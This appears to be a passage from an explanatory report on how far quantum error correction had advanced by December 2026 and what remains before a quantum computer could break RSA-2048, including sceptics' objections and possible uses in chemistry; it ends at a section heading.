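All the resource estimates assume that a larger code makes a logical qubit more reliable on real hardware. Nobody had clearly shown this before 2024, but by December 2026 researchers had done so with superconducting circuits, trapped ions and neutral atoms, and had run small computations on logical qubits. The leading superconducting and ion machines still have only about a hundred qubits. The best logical qubit fails about once in 200,000 rounds of error correction, whereas Gidney's attack on RSA-2048 needs an error rate of one in 10^15.

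### Google's surface-code memory

Google Quantum AI ran its 2024 experiment on a chip of 105 superconducting qubits. The largest surface-code patch, of distance 7, used 101 of them. Of these, 49 held the data, 48 carried out the checks, and four helped to remove leakage, which happens when a qubit leaves its 0 and 1 states for one of higher energy. The team stored a known logical state and ran up to 250 cycles of checks, each lasting 1.1 microseconds. It then measured every data qubit to see whether the decoder recovered the original state. It did this 100,000 times for each run length.

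To isolate the effect of size, the team ran smaller patches on the same chip, nine of distance 3 and four of distance 5, and averaged the results. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* reports that each step up in distance cut the error rate by a factor of 2.14, down to 0.143% per cycle at distance 7. That factor implies rates of about 0.3% at distance 5 and 0.65% at distance 3.

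The team also found the threshold by adding errors on purpose. The larger patches lost their advantage when about 20% of the checks detected an error. Without the added errors, fewer than 9% of the checks did.

For the distance-7 result, decoders processed the data after each run had finished. On a second chip, with 72 qubits, the team decoded a distance-5 patch as it ran, for up to a million cycles. The decoder kept pace with the data but took 63 microseconds on average to return a result. That delay hardly matters for a memory, but Gidney's design assumes a reaction time of ten microseconds.

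The team tested much larger distances with a repetition code, which is simpler because it corrects only bit flips or only phase flips. Errors became 8.4 times rarer with each step between distances 5 and 11, but the error rate levelled off at about 10^-10 per cycle because rare bursts damaged many qubits at once. Preskill notes in *Beyond NISQ* (2025) that these bursts struck the new chip only once an hour, compared with every ten seconds on Google's earlier hardware.

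A short experiment can overstate how much a larger code will help in a long computation. *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) describes a test on a cloud-accessible IBM chip. In rounds 3 to 13, the error rate was more than twice as high at distance 3 as at distance 6. By rounds 61 to 101, it was only 1.2 times as high, because the rate at distance 6 had risen from about 0.3% to 0.8% per round. Accumulated leakage or slow drift in the chip's surroundings may have caused this increase. Google's chips removed leakage in every cycle, which raised the 72-qubit chip's improvement per step by 35%.

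### Trapped ions on Helios

Quantinuum's Helios holds 98 barium ions and can bring any two of them together to interact. In October 2026 Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, reported a memory experiment much like Google's. They used a colour code, which needs fewer data qubits than a surface code of the same distance and makes some logical gates easier. Each run lasted 20 rounds:

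| Distance | Qubits | Runs | Failed runs | Logical error per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 0.055% |
| 5 | 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 0.0038% |
| 7 | 73 | 29,000 | 3 | 0.0005% |

At distance 7, the error rate was almost 300 times lower than Google's. The last row depends on only three failures, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from three to nine in a million. Errors became about 12 times rarer with each step (uncertainty range 10 to 15), and this estimate is more reliable because it uses all three rows.

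The difference between 2.14 and 12 greatly affects the size of a machine. At Google's rate of improvement, an error rate of 10^-15 would take about 13,000 physical qubits for each logical one. Starting from the Helios result, the same error rate would take nine more steps in distance and about 940 physical qubits. The Helios estimate assumes that a trend seen over two steps will continue for nine more, and a source of rare errors like the one in Google's repetition code would end that trend. Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories, whom Rojas quotes, said a scaled-up version could be reliable enough for useful computation with "less than a million physical qubits".

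Much of the gain came from reducing leakage, in which an ion leaves the two energy levels that encode 0 and 1. A barium ion has six other levels nearby, and an ion that falls into one of them spoils every gate it takes part in. Lavasani and colleagues used lasers to push leaked ions back, which reduced leakage 6.5-fold. Logical errors became four times rarer at distance 3 and eight times rarer at distance 5. The lasers worked while the machine was cooling and moving its ions anyway, so the correction took no extra time. Two-qubit gates are now the largest source of error, followed by errors that ions pick up while they wait or move.

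In *Beyond NISQ*, Preskill hoped for logical two-qubit gates much more accurate than the physical gates. Helios achieved this in the same set of experiments. Lavasani and colleagues ran sequences of up to 209 random operations on a pair of logical qubits. The error per operation was 0.007% at distance 5, compared with 0.095% for bare ions. They could not repeat the test at distance 7 because two logical qubits of that size need more than the 98 ions Helios has.

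These were all Clifford operations, which ordinary computers can simulate efficiently. Shor's algorithm also needs non-Clifford operations, such as Toffoli gates, which use up magic states. Lavasani and colleagues say the main step still missing is preparing magic states in larger and larger colour codes. They decoded all their results afterwards, although they found that three of their decoders could have kept up with the machine.

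### A computation with live decoding

Quantinuum's experiment, announced on 2 December 2026, included both missing elements on a small scale. *Real-time decoding of quantum kirigami for fast computation with a high-rate code* (Potter, 2026) describes a block of 30 data qubits that stored eight logical qubits, linked to a block of seven that prepared magic states. At the seven decision points described earlier, an NVIDIA graphics processor (GPU) decoded the check results and sent its output to Helios in time to determine the next operation.

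The larger block is a high-rate qLDPC code, and the smallest designs for superconducting and atomic machines depend on this type of code. The experiment therefore shows that such a code can be used in a computation, not only to store data. However, the code has a distance of only 3 and encodes eight logical qubits, far fewer than the 1,224 in one block of Cain and colleagues' design.

In the separate benchmark, decoding reduced the logical error from 10.79% to 0.719% per layer of operations, according to Ur Rehman. That is more than a thousand times the 0.0005% per round that the same machine achieved when storing information. A layer of operations involves more than a round of checks, so the figures are not directly comparable, but most of the difference comes from using a smaller code and from computing rather than storing. For the most complex test, which involved a Toffoli gate, the team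 did the final decoding after the run rather than live, as EconoTimes' *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding for Quantum Fault Tolerance* (2026) points out.

### The calculation with 70 logical qubits

The IBM and University of Chicago calculation used 70 logical qubits. The machine detected errors but did not correct them, and the team discarded the runs in which it detected any. Rojas nevertheless called the qubits "error corrected" in December 2026. The calculation was not new by then. *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (Qiu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two institutions announced it on 30 July. By December, other researchers had reproduced it on ordinary computers.

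The method comes from *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026). The current version of the paper describes a successor with 64 logical qubits, which ran on IBM Boston, a superconducting processor. The circuit used 76 physical qubits, 64 for the calculation and 12 for checks, or only about 1.2 per "logical qubit". The checks tested properties that every error-free run must have, and the team discarded any run that failed one.

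About one run in 2,600 passed, so the team needed some 3.6 million runs, which took 14.5 minutes, to collect 1,389 usable samples. Among those samples, the fidelity of the final state was at least 0.349, where 1 is a perfect match with the intended state. Discarding the runs that failed made the calculation much more accurate, as if each two-qubit gate had an error rate of 0.02% instead of 0.2%.

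Because runs with detected errors are discarded, the number of runs needed for each one kept grows exponentially with the length of the calculation. With a circuit twice as long and the same rate of detected errors, only about one run in seven million would pass. Martiel and colleagues write that error detection alone can't scale indefinitely.

The claim to have outperformed classical computers also failed. The 70-qubit circuit arranged its qubits in a line, so it could be simulated in about 159 GPU-hours. Martiel and colleagues then moved to a ring of 64 qubits to block that method. In November, Qiu and colleagues used eight GPUs to produce as many samples from the ring circuit as the quantum processor had, with a fidelity of at least 0.908. This took 864 seconds, slightly less than the quantum processor had taken.

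They traced the weakness to the checks. The T gates that make a circuit hard to simulate can go only where they will not disturb a check, and with good checks, nearly all such places are late in the circuit. Only one of the 314 T gates was in the first 50 of the 73 layers. T gates that come so late add little to the computation needed to simulate the circuit.

### Why the number of logical qubits misleads

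The number of logical qubits means little on its own. In November 2025 Quantinuum reported 48 logical qubits on Helios, with about two physical qubits for each, according to The Quantum Insider's *Illuminating Helios* (2025). The December 2026 computation stored eight logical qubits in its main block, and the record-setting memory consisted of one. The counts differ because Helios had 98 ions in all three cases, and its operators had to choose between many weakly protected logical qubits and a few well-protected ones.

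Machines with the same number of logical qubits can also differ in how they handle errors. Quantinuum and QuEra, a neutral-atom company, both announced 48 logical qubits. Quantinuum described its qubits as fully error-corrected, but *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* explains that QuEra's machine only detected errors. QuEra's code had distance 2, like the one behind Infleqtion's 30 logical qubits, so its checks could show that an error had happened but not which qubit it had affected.

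Discarding runs can lower the error rate even when a code also corrects errors. In *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions*, Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues (2026) stored two logical qubits on Helios in a distance-6 code with 20 data qubits. When they kept every run, the error rate was 0.0046% per logical qubit per cycle. When they discarded the 0.4% of runs in which the decoder was least certain, the error rate fell to 0.0009%. They discarded about twice as many runs as would otherwise have failed.

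That is a small loss for two logical qubits and 20 rounds, about one run in 10,000 for each logical qubit and round. At that rate, only about one computation in a million on the 1,400 logical qubits of Gidney's attack would get through its first hundred rounds. In a large machine, discarding is practical only for parts that the machine can replace, such as a magic state that a factory can prepare again without disturbing the rest of the computation.

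An announcement is therefore hard to interpret unless it gives the code's distance, the share of runs discarded, the error rate, and whether the logical qubits were computing or only storing data. There is no agreed standard, but Microsoft and the hardware company Qolab have proposed four conditions for calling a logical qubit scalable. *Scalable Logical Qubits* (Ivezic, 2026) applies the conditions to ten published studies and compares them with the rules of a $215 million contest run by the US Department of Energy, so the definition may soon affect who gets funding.

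### Superconducting circuits, trapped ions and neutral atoms

No type of hardware leads on every measure:

| | Superconducting circuits | Trapped ions | Neutral atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qubits | 105 on Google's chip | 98 on Helios | 80 in Infleqtion's experiment; 6,100 trapped without two-qubit gates |
| Two-qubit gate fidelity | about 99.8% on IBM Boston | 99.92% on Helios | 99.5% in 2023 |
| Length of one error-correction cycle | about 1 microsecond | a few milliseconds | one to a few milliseconds |
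| Which qubits can interact | neighbours on the chip | any pair, by moving ions | distant pairs, by moving atoms |
| Logical error per round in memory | 0.143% at distance 7 | 0.0005% at distance 7 | 0.62% at distance 5, over four rounds |

The Helios fidelity comes from *Quantinuum*, an online profile of the company. The IBM Boston fidelity is the value that made Martiel and colleagues' simulations match their experiment, and it applies to qubits they had selected for low error rates. A Harvard-led group reported the neutral-atom fidelity for gates on up to 60 atoms at once. A Caltech group trapped and controlled the array of 6,100 atoms in 2025 but did not make the atoms interact in pairs.

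**Speed.** *TCBP-JOBS* (2026) notes that superconducting machines are at least a thousand times faster per cycle than the others. The same paper explains that this speed makes decoding harder, because if check results arrive faster than the decoder can process them, the backlog grows and the computation slows exponentially. Google's decoder has about a microsecond per round. The neural-network decoders that Lavasani and colleagues tested took 0.2 to 0.5 milliseconds, fast enough for Helios but hundreds of times too slow for Google's chip. *An Architecture for Real-Time Quantum Error Correction with Neutral Atoms* (2026) likewise allows a GPU one millisecond per round.

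Any pair of ions in Helios can interact, according to *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026), so it can use error-correcting codes that need connections between distant qubits. One such code, by Berthusen and colleagues, needs about 3.5 times fewer physical qubits than a surface code of similar distance. But moving ions takes time, which is one reason the cycles are slow.

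**Error correction with neutral atoms.** In the neutral-atom experiment in the table, errors became 2.14 times rarer between distances 3 and 5. Google's headline figure is also 2.14, but *Quantum Technologies* (2026) warns against comparing the two. The atomic experiment lasted only four rounds, and its decoder had data on which atoms were missing, which makes errors easier to correct. Google's figure comes from a fit to much longer runs at three distances.

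The number of qubits in leading experiments has grown slowly. One common test is to run a random circuit that is hard to simulate. Google used 53 qubits for this in 2019. *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (2026) lists later runs with 83 qubits on the Chinese processor Zuchongzhi 3.0 and 98 on trapped ions, and adds one with 78 on IBM's Nighthawk. The largest of these used less than twice as many qubits as Google did in 2019. A forecaster who assumes that the number of usable qubits doubles every year or two is predicting much faster growth than these experiments have shown. The main progress has been in accuracy, which determines how much a larger machine could do.

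### The gap that remains

The table compares Gidney's design for breaking RSA-2048 with the best result so far on each measure. No single experiment has achieved all of these results.

| | Best demonstrated by early December 2026 | Needed for RSA-2048 |
|---|---|---|
| Logical error rate | 5 × 10^-6 per round in memory; 7 × 10^-5 per two-qubit Clifford operation | 10^-15 per round |
| Logical qubits | 48 with about two physical qubits each; 8 at distance 3; 1 at distance 7 | about 1,400 at distance 25 |
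| Operations in sequence | 209 two-qubit Clifford operations, decoded afterwards; 7 decisions with live decoding | about 700 million Toffoli gates per run |
| Running time | about 1 second of continuous correction with live decoding, in memory only | about 12 hours per run, for about nine runs |

Breaking ECC-256 would take a similar number of logical qubits but a much shorter computation. Other uses could tolerate more errors. *Scaling Pêlagos* (2026) puts the required error rate at about 10^-12 for algorithms with billions of operations, and Berthusen and colleagues think that 10^-6 to 10^-8 per logical gate would already allow some valuable calculations. Helios's error rate is about 70 times 10^-6, the easier end of that range.

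The error rate has the largest gap, a factor of five billion, but extra qubits close that gap faster than the others. If errors keep falling 12-fold with each step in code distance, a logical qubit made of about 940 ions would reach the required error rate. Storing 1,400 logical qubits would then take about 1.3 million ions, over 13,000 times as many as Helios has, unless the machine used a code that needs fewer ions per logical qubit. Computing with them would also require a steady supply of magic states and a decoder that could handle all 1,400 logical qubits at once.

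The one-second running time in the table measures how long Google's system stayed stable, not how long it preserved a logical state. At distance 5, an error rate of about 0.3% per cycle destroys the stored information within a few hundred cycles, or less than a millisecond. On Helios, an error rate of five in a million would allow well over 100,000 rounds before a failure became more likely than not. At a few milliseconds each, those rounds would take several minutes, but nobody has run the distance-7 memory for more than 20 rounds.

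As error rates fall, they will also become harder to measure. Gidney's forecast for 2030 concerns an error rate of 10^-12, at which a logical qubit would fail on average once in a trillion operations. Seeing one failure would take about 12 days if each operation took one microsecond, but 95 years if each took three milliseconds. A group with a slow machine would have to test many logical qubits in parallel or infer the rate indirectly, and Lavasani and colleagues already expect indirect methods to be unavoidable.

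## What reasons are there to doubt that quantum computers will scale?

Some sceptics think nobody will ever build a quantum computer large enough to break RSA-2048, because something in nature prevents it. Others expect such a machine to arrive later and cost more than companies say. Both groups often cite the same evidence, especially the failure of quantum computers to factor any interesting number. The cr.yp.to blog (2025) lists the first group's claim among the things that discourage people from replacing vulnerable cryptography.

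### The factoring record

A group at IBM factored 15 with a quantum computer in 2001, another group factored 21 in 2012, and an attempt to factor 35 failed in 2019. Sceptics conclude from this record that quantum computers are nowhere near factoring a number of more than 600 digits.

Gutmann and Neuhaus (2025), in *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer, an Abacus*, argue that even the quantum factorisations of 15 and 21 should not count. Both experiments used "compiled" circuits, which their designers had simplified using the already known factors. This reduced the number of qubits from eight to two for 15, and from ten to two for 21. Other researchers exposed the trick by showing that two qubits could "factor" a 20,000-digit number in the same way.

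Some larger records depend on numbers that are easy to factor. One paper reported that a D-Wave machine had factored ten 2048-bit numbers, but the two factors of each number differed by only 2 or 6. When the factors are 6 apart, adding 9 to the number gives a perfect square, and its square root is midway between the factors. For example, 391 + 9 is 400, the square of 20, so the factors of 391 are 20 − 3 and 20 + 3. Gutmann and Neuhaus wrote a program for the VIC-20, a home computer from 1981, that factors each of the ten numbers in about 16.5 seconds. They also matched the records for 15 and 21 with a dog trained to bark three times, since both numbers are divisible by three.

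Supporters of quantum computing accept most of this. In *Why haven't quantum computers factored 21 yet?*, Gidney (2025) agrees that nobody has properly factored 21, and explains why it is much harder to factor than 15. Shor's algorithm consists mostly of multiplications. For 15, a typical series of multipliers is 2, 4 and then 1 six times. Multiplying by 1 takes no gates, and multiplying by 4 only moves bits around. For 21, the multipliers after the first alternate between 4 and 16, and neither has such a shortcut. The circuit for 15 has 21 two-qubit gates, while Gidney's circuit for 21 has 2,405.

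Hardware can therefore improve a lot without setting a new factoring record. At a two-qubit gate fidelity of 99%, all the gates in the circuit that factors 15 would work 81% of the time, but all the gates in the circuit for 21 would work only once in about 30 billion attempts. At Helios's 99.92%, the circuit for 21 would run without gate errors about 15% of the time. A determined group could perhaps factor 21 properly today, but somewhat larger numbers would still need error correction.

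### Why progress might look sudden

In the comments on his April 2026 post *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, Aaronson compared asking when a quantum computer will factor 35 to asking the Manhattan Project in 1943 for "at least a small nuclear explosion". Uranium below the critical mass does not explode at all. Similarly, he argued, quantum computers will not factor impressive numbers until error correction works, and after that the numbers will grow extremely fast.

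Gidney (2025), in *Quantum Error Correction goes FOOM*, illustrates this with a series of experiments by one group, first at a university and later at Google. Each used a repetition code to protect a single ordinary bit:

| Year | Qubits in the code | Half-life of the stored bit |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 9 | about 0.1 milliseconds |
| 2021 | 21 | 3 milliseconds |
| 2023 | 51 | 300 milliseconds |
| 2024 | 59 | 2 hours |

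The half-life grows exponentially with the number of qubits. If the number of qubits also grows exponentially over time, the half-life barely seems to change for years and then rises sharply. The last jump was also partly due to a change in the chip's design, called gap engineering, which greatly reduced the damage from cosmic rays and similar impacts. In 2023, these impacts were occasionally disabling the whole chip.

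Gidney expects the same pattern for surface codes. In his example, each fourfold increase in physical qubits squares the logical error rate, from 0.1% to one in a million and then to one in a trillion. This is too optimistic for Google's 2024 chip, whose measured error rate fell by a factor of 2.14 with each step in code distance. At that rate, the first fourfold increase would reduce the error rate only to about 0.007%. Reaching one in a trillion would take three fourfold increases rather than two, to about 8,000 physical qubits for one logical qubit. Progress would still look sudden from outside, but would start later.

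### What would count as an earlier sign?

Aaronson's comparison is convincing only if there are other ways to measure progress than factoring. In 1943, physicists could point to a reactor in Chicago that had sustained a chain reaction the year before. Gidney suggests watching whether surface codes become more reliable as they grow, which they now do, and whether neutral-atom machines can keep replacing the atoms they lose.

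Aaronson's milestone is factoring 15 with Shor's algorithm on error-corrected qubits. After that, he thinks factoring 2048-bit numbers should "merely" be a matter of scaling up. But the circuit for 15 has only two Toffoli gates and relies on shortcuts that make 15 unusually easy to factor. Factoring 21 on error-corrected qubits would be a better test, because Gidney's circuit for it has 369 Toffoli gates.

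Gutmann and Neuhaus propose a stricter test. A third party would multiply pairs of random primes, each 64 or 128 bits long, and discard the primes. The experimenters would have to factor ten of these products without first using an ordinary computer to simplify the problem. An ordinary computer could factor the products easily, but no known trick would let a quantum computer do so.

This test would come late, but perhaps early enough to be a useful warning. The number of gates needed to factor a number grows roughly as the cube of its length, so scaling down Gidney and Ekerå's 2019 design gives about 700,000 Toffoli gates for a 128-bit number. Factoring a 2048-bit number would take 16 times as many logical qubits, each made of two to three times as many physical qubits, so the machine would need roughly 40 times as many physical qubits in total. If the number of physical qubits doubled every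 1 to 2.5 years, that increase would take 5 to 13 years. Better algorithms or faster investment could shorten this time considerably, and a company could skip the smaller numbers.

### Correlated noise

Noise was an early objection to quantum computing. Soon after Shor published his algorithm, the physicist William Unruh showed that noise would swamp a direct implementation of it. According to *What is our Mundus Computationalis?*, Unruh reportedly gave up this objection once theorists had proved that fault tolerance was possible. In Preskill's summary, their proof requires that noise be neither too strong nor too strongly correlated. Gil Kalai, a mathematician and retired professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, has argued since 2005 that real machines will not meet these conditions.

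Kalai's argument about correlation assumes that entangling two qubits always exposes both to shared noise. More precisely, Kalai (2026) conjectures in *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Physical Cat States* that whenever a machine puts two physical qubits into a maximally entangled state, there is a small probability that both lose their information completely.

The standard theory includes this for qubits that interact directly. The disagreement is about qubits that become entangled through a third qubit. Suppose each two-qubit gate has a 0.5% chance of scrambling both its qubits, and a machine entangles qubits 1 and 3 by linking each to qubit 2. Under the standard theory, qubits 1 and 3 are both scrambled only if both gates fail, which happens about once in 40,000 attempts. Kalai conjectures that it happens about once in 200 attempts, as often as a single gate fails.

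Kalai concludes that good logical qubits are impossible. He reasons that in a surface code, measuring the other qubits can leave almost any pair entangled, so almost every pair would share errors. These errors would come in bursts too large for the code to correct.

The physicist Aram Harrow, who debated Kalai in 2012, objected in *Nature does not conspire* (2012) that quantum mechanics is linear, so no physical process can distinguish an arbitrary entangled state from an arbitrary unentangled one. Noise therefore cannot single out entangled qubits. Kalai replies that it doesn't have to, because the process that entangles the qubits also produces the shared noise. This answers Harrow's point, but Kalai has not identified a physical mechanism. He says he worked backwards, looking for noise that would defeat error correction, and that the conjecture alone should not change anyone's opinion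 of quantum computers.

Kalai predicts that the effect should appear in circuits with hundreds or thousands of gates, and perhaps even tens. Aaronson considers this refuted, because in experiments of that size the overall accuracy matched the product of the individual gate accuracies. Kalai (2026) responds in *Scott Aaronson’s View of my View About Quantum Computing* that he never predicted otherwise. He is right that this evidence does not settle the matter, because if 37% of runs have no errors, the others could still typically have either one error or fifty.

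Error-correction experiments are a better test, because clustered errors make a code fail. Kalai acknowledges that the surface codes of distance 3 to 7 appear to conflict with his conjecture. In April 2026 he told Boger, a QuEra executive who interviewed him, that the codes were not yet strong enough to refute his theory.

The Helios results, which came six months later, are harder to reconcile with Kalai's rate for shared errors. The distance-7 experiment used 73 qubits for 580,000 rounds in total, with a two-qubit gate error of about 0.08%. If bursts had struck the whole code at Kalai's rate, they would have spoiled about 230 runs, but only three failed. The code could have corrected clusters of up to three errors, but such clusters would have had to occur in most rounds to affect all 2,628 pairs of qubits at that rate. This is only a rough test, since Kalai gives the rate as a ballpark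 figure. He suggests testing this directly by adding shared errors to a standard noise model and finding the rate that best fits the experimental data.

Kalai's other argument, developed with Guy Kindler, assumes only ordinary noise. He and Kindler argue that small quantum computers without error correction can solve only problems that are easy for ordinary computers. Good error correction requires even less noise than outperforming an ordinary computer does, so Kalai concludes that it is unachievable too. He predicts that engineers will be unable to reduce gate errors below a certain level.

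He told Boger that Google's 2019 experiment with 53 qubits would directly refute this argument if its results are valid. He and several colleagues have analysed the data and consider it unreliable. But even if they are right, error rates have since fallen far enough for larger error-correcting codes to outperform smaller ones on three kinds of hardware. Any limit on how far error rates can fall must therefore be below the threshold for error correction, so error correction would still work at that limit.

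### Errors too rare to see

Current experiments could miss a problem that occurs rarely. Gidney raised this point in a comment on Aaronson's December 2025 post, after Aaronson wrote that circuits with thousands of operations had revealed no new kinds of error.

His example was the error floor of Google's repetition code, which was about one error per million rounds before gap engineering lowered it to one per ten billion. Even the old floor would have been very hard to notice in Google's surface code, because it would add only one failure to the roughly 1,400 that already occur every million rounds. The Helios experiment was too short to reveal a floor at the old rate, since its 580,000 rounds would contain only about half such an error on average.

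If the logical error rate could not fall below 10^-10, an attack on RSA-2048 would fail. Each run of Gidney's design has about 7 × 10^13 opportunities for a logical error, so about 7,000 errors would occur. Larger machines could also have more frequent bursts of errors. If the hourly bursts on Google's chip became more frequent in proportion to the number of qubits, a machine with 900,000 qubits would have one about every 0.4 seconds, though each might affect only a small area.

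This is why Gidney will declare victory over Kalai and other sceptics only when the error rate falls to about 10^-12 per logical Clifford operation, which he gave a more than 90% chance of happening before 2030. Ordinary failures would then be so rare that an unexpected one would be obvious without statistics.

This forecast is bolder than it may seem. Google's chips would have to reach an error rate of 10^-12, a hundred times below their present floor. On Helios, the best error rate for logical two-qubit operations is 7 × 10^-5, about 70 million times too high. If errors continued to fall 12-fold with each step in code distance, a pair of logical qubits would need about 1,300 ions in total to reach 10^-12, and Helios has 98. Gidney's probability therefore depends on machines becoming much larger, physical qubits becoming much better, or both, within three years.

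Meeting the criterion would refute both of Kalai's arguments but leave some of the machine untested. Clifford operations would not test magic states, which they do not use, and a demonstration on one or two logical qubits could not rule out a problem that appears only when hundreds are entangled.

### Could quantum mechanics itself fail?

Kalai accepts quantum mechanics, but the computer scientist Leonid Levin doubts that it is accurate enough for a large quantum computer to work. In an equal superposition of all the states of 1,000 qubits, each amplitude is about 10^-150. Levin points out that physicists have never verified a law to much more than a dozen decimal places, so he sees no reason to trust quantum mechanics to hundreds.

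The usual reply is that a quantum computer does not need such precision. Any particular sequence of 1,000 coin tosses has a probability of about 10^-301, but nobody doubts probability theory because of this. Small errors in quantum gates add up instead of multiplying, and error correction can work when each gate is correct about 99.9% of the time.

Levin does not give a number of qubits at which quantum mechanics should fail. If it failed for amplitudes below 10^-12, equal superpositions of all basis states would fail at about 80 qubits. Random-circuit experiments have already used 83 and 98 qubits without any reported breakdown of quantum mechanics.

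The Oxford physicist Tim Palmer, best known for his work on chaos and climate, makes the much more specific prediction that Shor's algorithm will lose its advantage above a certain number of qubits. Standard quantum mechanics uses 2^(N+1) − 2 continuous numbers to describe the state of N qubits. Palmer (2025), in *Rational Quantum Mechanics*, proposes that these numbers can take only certain rational values, so that each qubit carries a finite number of bits, L. N qubits would then carry only N × L bits. The limit is roughly log₂ L qubits, because beyond that there would be less than one bit for each number in the standard description.

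Palmer assumes that gravity determines L. The heavier the qubit and the further apart its two states, the smaller L becomes. For a quantum dot, a qubit based on a single electron, he estimates that L is between 10^64 and 10^70, which gives a limit of about 200 qubits. Because the limit depends on the logarithm of L, this millionfold uncertainty changes the limit by only about 20 qubits. He estimates limits of about 300 qubits for photons and 400 for ions. He also calculates a limit of 1,000 for a deliberately extreme case, a photon with a wavelength comparable to the size of the observable universe, and thinks no technology could exceed it.

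The limit applies to perfect qubits whose entanglement is spread over all their possible states, so a machine could have millions of noisy physical qubits without contradicting it. According to the University of Oxford's *Rational quantum mechanics*, the theory predicts that Shor's algorithm will begin to fail when a few hundred error-corrected qubits are entangled. Current machines are too small to test this, but Palmer thinks a test could be possible within five years. Running the algorithm successfully on more than 400 logical ion qubits would contradict his estimate for ions, and running it on more than 1,000 logical qubits of any kind would contradict the general limit.

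Ivezic (2026), in *The 1,000-Qubit Ceiling That Probably Isn’t*, points out that Palmer's numbers come from a model of gravitational collapse, and that an underground experiment in Italy ruled out the simplest version of that model. Palmer uses the model's formula for the timescale but not the process that would have produced the radiation the experiment looked for, so the result doesn't rule out his theory. However, no experiment supports his value of L.

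A limit of 1,000 qubits might not protect all current cryptography, because one design for breaking ECC-256 needs 835. Palmer assumes that breaking RSA-2048 takes 2,049 perfect qubits, while Gidney's circuit needs about 1,400. But Palmer estimates that the limit for real hardware is 200 to 400 qubits, which would rule out every attack described so far. Aaronson welcomes the concrete prediction but expects experiments to refute it before long. He adds that confirming Palmer's theory would change physics more than any discovery of the past hundred years.

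### Slower and more expensive than planned

Doubts about engineering can lower a near-term forecast far more than a small chance that quantum computing is impossible. Suppose someone gives a 5% probability that it is impossible and, if it is possible, a 20% probability of a CRQC by 2030. The overall probability of a CRQC by then is 19%. Ruling out impossibility would raise this only to 20%, whereas halving the second estimate because of engineering problems would lower it to 9.5%. In *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail*, Aaronson likewise distinguishes criticism of today's noisy machines from Kalai's claim that fault tolerance is out of reach.

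The engineering argument is that equipment that works for a hundred qubits may not work for 900,000, and that fixing one part of the machine can make another worse. Several problems are already clear for superconducting machines like the one in Gidney's design:

- *Wiring and cooling.* The qubits work only at a few hundredths of a degree above absolute zero or colder. Their control signals usually come from warmer electronics through cables, which carry heat into the refrigerator. Even one cable per qubit would mean 900,000 cables. Moving the electronics inside would reduce the cabling, but the electronics also give off heat.
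- *Fabrication.* The machine would need as many qubits as about 8,600 of Google's 105-qubit chips. Engineers would have to make much larger chips or link many small ones without lowering the fidelity. If one qubit in a thousand were defective, the code would have to work around 900 of them.
- *Control.* Reading the surface code's check qubits every microsecond would produce roughly 450 billion results a second, and the decoder would have to interpret them quickly enough to choose the next operations.

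Trapped ions and neutral atoms avoid much of this wiring, but they need precisely aimed lasers and a way to move or replace thousands of particles. They also run much more slowly.

No known law of physics prevents engineers from solving these problems, and designs that need fewer qubits make them easier. Aaronson calls building such a machine "merely a staggeringly hard engineering problem", a view that counters claims of impossibility but gives little indication of when the machine will be finished. Gidney names three remaining barriers: the quality, quantity and speed of qubits. In December 2025 he predicted that engineers would overcome the quality barrier within five years, but he gave no date for the other two. He also warned that adding qubits complicates the wiring, which engineers must manage without reducing the qubits' quality.

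## What else would a quantum computer be useful for, and how soon?

A quantum computer large enough to break public-key cryptography might not do much else well enough to repay its cost. Aaronson (2024) told national security officials in a September talk, *Quantum Computing*, that simulating chemistry and materials could plausibly help with batteries, drugs and solar cells, "maybe even in the next few years", but he gave no probability.

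The evidence for the proposed uses varies widely. A reader named Dan, commenting on Aaronson's December 2025 post, suggested separating proven speedups from hoped-for ones. This ranking mostly follows his:

| Use | Speedup over ordinary computers | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking RSA and elliptic curves | exponential, compared with the best known methods | a fast ordinary method might exist |
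| Simulating how quantum systems change over time | exponential, compared with the best known general methods | few commercial uses so far |
| Estimating ground-state energies in chemistry | possibly large, given a good starting guess | a good guess also helps ordinary computers |
| Search and optimisation | quadratic | slow quantum gates may cancel it out |
| Machine learning and finance | quadratic, or none identified | often no clear argument for a speedup |

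The first two uses have equally strong theoretical support. A programmer can rewrite any quantum algorithm, including Shor's, as a simulation of a quantum system changing over time, so an ordinary computer that could simulate all such systems efficiently could also break RSA. But as Dan pointed out, industrial chemists mostly want static properties, for which the theoretical support is weaker.

### Why chemistry needs a good guess

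The most studied static property is a molecule's ground-state energy, the lowest energy its electrons can have. Chemists use differences between these energies to predict reactions and aim for "chemical accuracy", an error of about 1 kilocalorie per mole.

A state with a definite energy changes over time only in its phase, which rotates at a rate proportional to the energy. The quantum computer simulates this rotation and measures its rate with a Fourier transform, much as Shor's algorithm finds a period. But it has to start from an approximation of the ground state, which also contains other states. If the ground state makes up a fraction γ of this starting state, each run returns the ground state's energy with probability γ, so the computer needs about 1/γ runs.

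The simplest guess puts the electrons in one fixed arrangement. In *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry*, Koh, Gratsea and colleagues (2026) calculated that such a guess contributes 44.7% of their best approximation of one molecule's ground state with one choice of orbitals, and 4.7% with another. That would mean about 2 runs with the first choice and about 21 with the second.

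Some guesses are far worse. For a model of P450, an enzyme that helps the body break down drugs, a standard classical method passed strict convergence tests but produced a state whose energy was too high by at least 20 times the margin for chemical accuracy. Starting from that state instead of the correct one could multiply the number of runs by more than ten billion.

Aaronson told Dan that quantum computers still have "a real shot" at a speedup, because they can start from a rough guess and move closer to the true ground state. He admitted that it is hard to prove anything about this. Dan answered that a classical algorithm could probably exploit any good guess too. Aaronson replied that a classical algorithm would still need some clever method to match the quantum computer.

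### How the FeMoco estimates fell

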